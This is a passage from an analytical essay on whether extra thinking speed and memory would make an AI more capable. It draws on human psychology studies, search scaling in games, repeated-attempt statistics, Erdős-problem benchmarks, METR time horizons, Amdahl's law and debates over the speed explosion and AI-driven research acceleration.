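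Experts acquire such judgement through practice with clear feedback. Sotala cites a survey which found that weather forecasters and accountants perform well, while stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, even after reading forty times as many documents.

### Speed, memory and intelligence in people

Psychologists have studied whether people with faster reactions or larger working memories reason better. Most of this work concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge.

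Quicker people tend to reason somewhat better. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed Tasks Influence the Relation between Mental Speed and Reasoning Ability* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and reasoning scores, meaning that shorter times went with higher scores. The correlation was still −0.32 after the researchers separated out the effect of the test's time limit. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 18% and 10% respectively.

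A correlation doesn't show that speed causes better reasoning. To test whether it does, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, gave people nicotine through the skin without telling them whether they had received it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and the delay of a brain signal, but the researchers found no effect on intelligence test scores. They suggest that some structural feature of the brain produces both quick reactions and good reasoning.

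The experiment is only weak evidence that there is no effect. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the same work, gives a p-value of 0.078, not far from the usual threshold of 0.05, and the test statistic implies a sample of about 45 people. An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found higher scores on a reasoning test after smoking, but smokers know whether they have smoked, which could have affected their scores. Nicotine also speeds people up only slightly, and nobody has tested the effect of running a person at forty times normal speed.

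#### Why training memory doesn't raise intelligence

Working memory is more closely related to reasoning. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. An influential early study found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 and concluded that reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity. Later analyses that combined many studies found correlations of 0.48, 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the tests and methods, which correspond to 23%, 52% and 72% shared variation. Some of the overlap is artificial, because a few studies used arithmetic problems to measure both abilities.

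If a larger working memory made people more intelligent, memory training should raise their intelligence. A typical exercise shows a stream of items and asks whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. In an early experiment, people who practised a version of this for about 25 minutes a day improved on intelligence tests, and those who trained for longer improved more. But the researchers compared them with people who had done no training. In a better-controlled experiment, people who trained for 20 days improved by 44% on the exercise but no more than the control groups on the intelligence test.

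Meta-analyses of working memory training have mostly found no gain in intelligence. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved scores on other tests of working memory, but it brought no convincing gain in verbal or nonverbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group had also received some treatment. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, analysed 33 comparisons with 2,729 healthy young and middle-aged adults. The average gain in fluid intelligence was 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.8.

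Training seems to enlarge people's memory only slightly. In a meta-analysis that Hagemann and colleagues describe, people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, but only about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. If the correlation of 0.72 were due entirely to memory causing intelligence, a gain of 0.3 should still raise intelligence by about 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points. That is above the range that Rodas and colleagues found, although the two analyses cover different studies.

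#### Storage and control

Hagemann and colleagues temporarily reduced people's working memory instead of training it. Sixty students solved visual pattern-completion puzzles while doing one of four other tasks. Some of these tasks occupied only the storage of words or images. Another, making up random numbers, occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention and manipulates what the mind is holding.

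The random-number task lowered puzzle scores, but the storage tasks did not. The interference explained 15% of the variation in puzzle scores. When a second group did the same extra tasks during tests of working memory itself, the interference explained about 40% of the variation in those scores. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory does affect reasoning, but that most of the difference in reasoning between people must come from something else. The samples were small groups of university students in their early twenties.

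A much simpler test also separates storage from control. People repeat a string of digits either in order, which requires storage, or backwards, which also requires rearranging the digits. Scores on the backward version are almost twice as closely related to intelligence.

Speed and memory may also be connected. One theory holds that working memory refreshes its items one at a time, and that an item fades if its turn comes too late. A person who could refresh items faster would hold more of them. But a whole brain emulation on faster hardware would speed up fading as much as refreshing, so it would hold no more than the original brain. Its designers would have to change how the mind works for extra speed to increase its working memory.

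A longer context window mainly adds storage, which made little difference in these experiments. A model also has to find the relevant items and relate them to each other. In the tests with eight similar passages, models confused the passages even though the text fit in the window. If machines resemble people here, better control of attention would improve reasoning more than more space would.

People's working memories differ by only a few chunks, so experiments on people are weak evidence about a memory hundreds of thousands of times as large. An analyst who could hold every filing in mind at once might spot a contradiction that she would never think to search for, though she would still have to recognise it as a contradiction.

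## What do experiments show about trading thinking time for ability?

We can test the effect of speed on a computer program by giving it forty times as long on the same problem and changing nothing else, but we can't run a brain at forty times its normal speed. If speed can substitute for quality, the program should keep improving as it gets more time. Programs usually do improve, and sometimes they keep improving for a long time. On some problems, though, a program stays stuck for as long as anyone has been willing to run it, and a better program then solves them.

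### Chess and Hex

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling an engine's thinking time adds about 50 to 70 Elo points, and less at long time limits. At 60 points per doubling, an engine would score 59% against a copy of itself with half the time. With forty times as long as the copy, a little over five doublings, it would score about 86%. The gain is large, but each equal step in strength takes twice as much time as the one before.

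Better training can replace some thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. In these programs, a neural network learns by playing against itself and then guides a search through possible moves. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well while using roughly a tenth as much during the game. A less-trained program can likewise make up for its weaker judgement by searching more.

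*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's data to study the effect of search alone. The programs all examined 64 positions per search in training, and only the number they examined during play varied. Their strength changed so regularly that a formula fitted to part of the data accurately predicted the rest.

A program searching in chess or Hex has the exact rules, so every line of play it explores could really happen, and the result is clear when the game ends. Most work lacks these two advantages. The analyst's assistant, for example, can't run a company's next year forty times to see which forecast comes true.

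### Longer reasoning

A language model can use extra time to extend one chain of reasoning or to make many separate attempts at the same question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, uses the term "test-time scaling" for both, as well as for searching through partial solutions and checking or ranking finished ones.

Additional reasoning time tends to help less as the total grows. In Artificial Analysis's tests of GPT-6 Astra, doubling the time per task added nine points to the index score at the lowest effort settings but only two at the highest.

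Extra reasoning sometimes makes models' answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models simple questions padded with irrelevant details. For example, they asked how many fruits someone has while also giving a probability about the variety of apple. The longer that year's Claude models reasoned, the more the details distracted them. The researchers designed the questions to expose this problem, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

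### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A machine fast enough to make a hundred attempts can therefore turn a rare success into a likely one, but it gains nothing on a problem it has no chance of solving.

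An average success rate doesn't show this difference. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve the same 2% of problems and never the rest. After a hundred attempts at each problem, the first model would have solved about 87% of the benchmark, and the second still only 2%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems. If every problem had carried the same one-in-eight chance, the two runs would have solved about 11 different problems, with one or none in common.

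Repeated attempts also need a person or program that can recognise the right answer. A program can test computer code by running it, but a hundred essays that include two good ones are of little use to a reader who has no time to judge them all. An alternative is to take the most common answer. This works if the model's wrong answers vary, but if it gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one 2% of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer is chosen.

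In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. With 10,000 attempts per problem, small models produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of a set of school and competition mathematics problems. Choosing an answer by voting or automatic scoring stopped improving after several hundred attempts, so many of the correct answers were never selected.

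A small programming test by the technology site VentureBeat also shows that attempts succeed much more often on some problems than on others. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, four models had three attempts at each of five bugs. All four models fixed the easiest bug every time, but none fixed the hardest, in which two errors masked each other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 15 attempts cost about a dollar in total, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed ten of its 15 for about $89. That money would have bought more than 1,300 DeepSeek attempts, but DeepSeek's three failures on the hardest bug are too few to show whether any of those attempts would have fixed it.

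### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

Mathematical proof is a good place to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more time, because software can check the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 open problems. To solve a conjecture, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs.

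Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models worked without human help or internet access, but had a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied software. Across all the attempts it solved five.

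| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no fraction works, however small. Its two successful attempts took 27 and 84 hours.

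#### What the better model bought

At the same price limit, earlier models solved none of the problems and Astra solved two. Astra solved both in all ten attempts, so its success on them was not luck. Its tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Sol could generate roughly twice as much text for its $300, but the extra reasoning did not make up for the difference between the models.

However, each earlier model had only one attempt per problem. A model with a 20% chance of solving problem 74 would usually have failed, and Adamczewski and Bloom report no larger budgets for these models. A similar case came up in August, when OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that trying other models on the same problems, even without hints, revealed an "overhang" of proofs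 already within reach. But the people who tried this knew which problems had just turned out to be solvable. Otherwise, they would have had to spend the same effort on many other problems.

#### What the extra spending bought

Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. More spending raised the total to five, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Each additional solution therefore cost at least $65,000.

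All the successful attempts on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so longer runs mattered, and repeating the original $300 attempt might not have been enough. Repetition probably helped too, because two of the problems were solved only once in three tries.

Most of the money went to attempts that produced no solution. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 other problems, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. With a 2% chance of success on every attempt, it would have failed all 172 only about 3% of the time. Its average chance on these problems, at the budgets it had, was therefore probably below 2%.

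Requiring a Lean proof may hide some of Astra's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might have found an argument but used up its budget before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, two months later, counting solutions from any source. At least five of these were among the 56 that Astra had failed to solve in repeated attempts. OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month, solving many of the problems at once. The solutions came so soon that no one can call the problems out of reach for machines, but they don't show how much was due to a better model and how much to computation.

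### How people and agents use extra hours

People who fail to solve a problem in an hour often understand it better after a second hour. METR's RE-Bench (2024) tested whether AI agents benefit from time in the same way. It had seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. Human experts, 61 in all, made 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks.

When both sides had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions over ten times as fast as the experts, so they quickly found a decent one, but they made poorer use of the remaining time.

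Those agents ran on models from 2024, and agents on later models can work productively for much longer. For example, Astra disproved Erdős's problem 1 after 84 hours, though no mathematicians were given the same amount of time for comparison. RE-Bench's tasks later became part of a larger METR suite, which compares people and agents differently.

### METR's time horizon

Instead of giving people and agents equal time, METR asks how long a task takes a person and how often an agent can complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

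1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

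where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, because the two hours are a person's time. METR excludes long tasks that are only piles of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because many copies could do them at once. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

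The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the leading model's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. After enlarging the task suite in January, METR (2026) estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

#### Why the scale fails above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The suite has few tasks of that length, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is also longer than any in the suite, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

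Estimates below that limit were already very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of method adds more uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

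*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might alter the trend.

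METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

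#### Horizons on real work

Success on actual jobs drops at much shorter task lengths than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the same measure was four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

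Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's professionals are new to each task, while a company's own researchers know their code and may finish the same job up to ten times as fast, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale can count as one hour on the company's. Naam puts the full gap between projections from METR's scale and the companies' data at 33 to 41 times, so a factor of three or four would remain even after the largest such correction. Benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, both of which much research lacks.

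#### What models can do without writing out their reasoning

Comparing time horizons with and without written reasoning gives a rough idea of what thinking time contributes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that when Astra answers immediately, with no written chain of thought, its 50% horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. With written reasoning and tools, the older Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's suite. The two suites contain different tasks, so the ratio between these horizons is not an exact measure of the gain.

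The researchers had forecast that horizons without written reasoning might pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra was well ahead of that forecast, so a better model can now do immediately what an older one would have had to work out in writing. Similarly, Jones found that in Hex, more training reduced the search a program needed.

### Does failure come at a constant rate?

In its first post on time horizons, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organisation observed that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the single steps. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

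success rate = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well. He also noticed that people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because people correct more of their mistakes.

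More recent data fit a constant failure rate less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, when the second should have been about 5%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in more than length. Success also varied with the type of work, and agents succeeded on 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code to run finished models.

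METR's data show a similar problem with short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. An agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from running GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If task length alone determined its success, it would have had between a 40% and a 63% chance on each attempt. With those odds, it would have succeeded on all six of six attempts for at most 7% of the tasks, and failed on all six for at most 7%.

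Ord's idea can still hold if each task has its own half-life. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 50% of three-hour tasks and 39% of six-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes come from the second group. With a single half-life, the success rate would have dropped from 50% to 25%. Such a mixture would produce the slow decline in OpenAI's figures.

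The difference matters a great deal for a fast machine. Speed does not change the half-life, because *t* is the length of the task, not the time the agent spends on it. An agent forty times as fast as a person makes a fatal mistake forty times as soon, but it can then start again. On a four-hour task with a one-hour half-life, it could make forty attempts in the time a person needs for one, and at least one would succeed 92% of the time. On the kind of task that GPT-5 failed every time, all forty attempts might fail.

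Checking partway through would help even more. If the agent could test its work after each hour's worth of the task and redo only the parts that failed, it would need two tries per part on average, or eight in all. At forty times human speed, this would take 12 minutes. Restarting the whole task after each failure would take 16 attempts on average, or 96 minutes.

Both figures assume that a test takes no time. If the analyst had to judge each attempt herself, and took the 109 minutes that professionals averaged on GDPval, she would spend about 29 hours reviewing before she found a good one, compared with four hours to do the task herself.

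## What would a fast mind still have to wait for?

A faster assistant would hardly shorten the job once the analyst needs 29 hours to check work that took minutes to produce. Other jobs depend on laboratories, factories or the people who approve the result, and faster thinking by a machine doesn't speed up any of these.

### Infinite speed in four years

The boldest argument for speed, the speed explosion, leaves out such delays. Chalmers credits it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 online essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling of computer speed takes two years as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are machines running on the computers they design, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months and so on, so an endless series of doublings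 would take four years in total.

After four years, the speed would be infinite. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out, but he thinks brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could still go far beyond the speed of brains.

After Yudkowsky posted a short version on the Extropians mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) raised two objections there. The first was that computer power is not the same as smartness. Another member replied that it doesn't have to be, because the argument starts with machines that already equal people, and from there more speed is enough.

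Hanson's second objection was that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years. This assumption is the weak point, because each interval in the series is half as long as the last only if nothing but the researchers' thinking takes time.

Suppose instead that the first two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months of waiting for a factory to make the new chips. The thinking time halves with each generation, but the factory time stays at six months. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, but always more than six months. After four years, the computers have not quite completed three doublings.

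Even so, after ten years they would have completed 14 doublings and would be about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the old human pace. A fixed delay limits how quickly each doubling can come, so their speed would never become infinite, but it would keep doubling.

Yudkowsky soon gave up the scenario as a forecast, writing in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He still considered it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He expected the singularity to arrive between one hour and one year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability. For the manufacturing this would require, he relied on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's work on very fast production.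 Nobody has built such a system, so his answer to the factory delay is still hypothetical.

### How much the slow part matters

Sotala applied Amdahl's law to programs running on many processors, but it works for any job in which only part of the work speeds up. In the formula, *f* is then the share of the job's original time spent on that part, and *n* is how many times faster that part goes.

| Share of the job that speeds up | Whole job, if that share goes 50 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
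|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times faster | 10 times |
| 99% | 34 times faster | 100 times |

In the middle row, going from 50 times to infinite speed adds little to the overall speedup. Halving the time taken by the slow tenth of the job would add much more, raising the speedup from 8.5 to about 15.

Suppose the analyst spends four weeks on a report, with three weeks of reading and writing and one week of waiting for companies to answer her questions. The assistant does the reading and writing in three hours but still waits a week for the answers, so it finishes less than four times as fast as she does.

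She could save a week by sending her questions on the first day and reading while she waits. The same change saves the assistant only three hours, because it has little work to do during the wait. A fast mind gains more from waiting fewer times than from working while it waits.

A fast mind could shorten the wait by running experiments at the same time instead of one after another. Suppose a laboratory needs to run ten experiments in sequence. Each takes a week and has two possible results, which determine the next experiment. Run one at a time, they take ten weeks. If each week the laboratory runs the next experiment together with both possible follow-ups, it covers two steps a week and finishes in five weeks, after 15 experiments. To finish in one week, it would have to run all 1,023 experiments that might be needed. A fast mind could plan all of them in an afternoon, but somebody would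 still have to pay for the equipment and samples.

Simulation can sometimes replace a wait. Engineers test a chip design in software before a factory makes it, because they know the rules the circuits follow. Nobody knows all the rules of a living cell, so a simulated drug trial could only reflect what its designers already believed about the drug. Better measurements can gradually move work from the laboratory to the computer, but people have to make them first.

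### A company with one week

AI research seems to need less waiting than most science because its experiments run on computers. But large experiments still take time, and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies to estimate how much speeding up researchers would help, starting with how much slowing them down would hurt.

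| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All like the world's best hundred |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

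AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year. All three companies have the same total computation and differ only in their labour.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour slows progress tenfold, a similar gain should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would progress far more slowly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to have just the amount of labour beyond which more stops helping.

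The comparison accounts for diminishing returns to adding people. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp and SlowCorp has a fifth as many, but Greenblatt and Lifland treat each difference as roughly a threefold change in useful labour.

By Amdahl's law, no amount of speed could produce the factor of 20 if more than 5% of NormalCorp's year went on waiting that nobody could shorten. Better researchers might reduce the waiting by choosing experiments well, but a three-month training run would feel to AutomatedCorp's staff like more than twelve years. The thought experiment sets this problem aside by ignoring any differences in how long computations take to run.

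#### Why the comparison might not work in both directions

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why losing labour might hurt more than gaining it helps. Some work is hard to do in a week because people need time to get started. A farm that loses nearly all its water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land would hardly help. If companies already balance their spending on researchers and chips, extra researchers might likewise help little without more chips.

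They doubt that this matters much, because the computation available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has kept proving useful. A commenter objected that the number that matters is how many experiments can be run at close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew with the computing budget, so the number of such experiments rose far less. A huge new workforce would then compete for the same few experiments.

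Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would mean training with about a thousand times less computation, which would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of improvements in method. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that small experiments could reveal everything. Researchers probably could not have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because it was too weak to learn to reason.

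SlowCorp's position is also artificial. It suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher and one week to use them, but developers built their present methods for far fewer chips and much longer training runs. Some of its slowness would come from this mismatch, and a company that had always worked under such conditions would do better. That part of the tenfold loss is no reason to expect a tenfold gain for AutomatedCorp.

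In their final defence, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. These aliens could use the same objections to argue that an ordinary human company would gain little from being so much faster than they are. This is a good reason not to assume that human speed is special. But both the aliens and people could find out how much speed would help by measuring how long their researchers wait for results. The factors of 10 and 20 are guesses that no experiment has tested.

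### What limits returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers a machine that has both speed and quality. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what else such a system would need, just as an air force with plenty of pilots may still be short of planes. He lists five limits:

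- The outside world has its own pace. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the previous one.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same problem.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
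- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do, for example by requiring clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits on the speed of signals and the density of computation.

Only the last of these limits is absolute. Given time, an AI could design a better measuring instrument, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to hold a powerful AI back heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them.

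#### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei applies this to biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could increase the rate at least tenfold, because a small number of people make these discoveries and often could have made them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

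CRISPR is a good example for the argument from speed and memory because the facts were already in print. A machine that had read and remembered all the biology literature might have connected them sooner. It would still have had to recognise which of many possible connections was worth testing, and then wait for the tests.

If AI made biological progress ten times as fast, the next 50 to 100 years of it would take five to ten years. Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one. Both would require going at least a hundred times as fast, but the first leaves more time for experiments to finish, and many discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. If each project needs three years of experiments, a thousand projects begun together produce nothing for three years and then a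 thousand results. Extra copies of an AI can increase the number of results, but even a faster AI would have to wait three years for the first one.

Some of the delay also comes from human rules, which people can change. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. He expects trials to become quicker if drugs improve, because a large effect shows up sooner than a small one.

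Amodei's forecast depends on assumptions about the AI as well as about biology. He expects powerful AI to help build better AI, but thinks that limits like these will make the effect smaller than people imagine. If the AI kept improving rapidly throughout the decade, his tenfold rate could be too low. His evidence for that rate comes mostly from the history of a few famous discoveries, which gives little information about how often equally talented people searched and found nothing.

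A discovery also has to become a product. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development, and 50% to giving workers more equipment and buildings. Even with faster research, most of that equipment and most of those buildings would still have to be built.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

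In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the idea that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than the one about the analyst's assistant. He argues that such an unusual prediction needs strong evidence, which nobody has provided, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow down.

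Rapid growth often slows. A famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, using the same kind of mathematics that produces infinite speed after four years. The population grew very fast for some decades, and then its growth slowed. By the time Thorstad wrote, forecasters expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

#### Do ideas get harder to find?

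Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by spending vastly more on research. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

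His figure for chips is less damaging to the speed explosion than it seems. If transistor numbers doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took roughly 14% more research than the last. In Yudkowsky's series, each generation of researchers would then have 14% more work to do than the previous one but think twice as fast. Each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, so the series would total 4.7 years instead of four. The growing need for research would barely delay the explosion if it were the only obstacle and grew no faster than in the past. Adding six months of manufacturing to every generation would delay it far more.

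The decline could become much steeper, though. According to Thorstad, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom, however much the researchers think, so they would at some point need a different kind of computer.

#### Bottlenecks

Under Amdahl's law, a single process that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the rest. Building AI takes mines, power plants and chip factories as well as ideas. Thorstad accepts that people may speed up all of these, but finds it implausible that every one could become thousands of times as efficient overnight.

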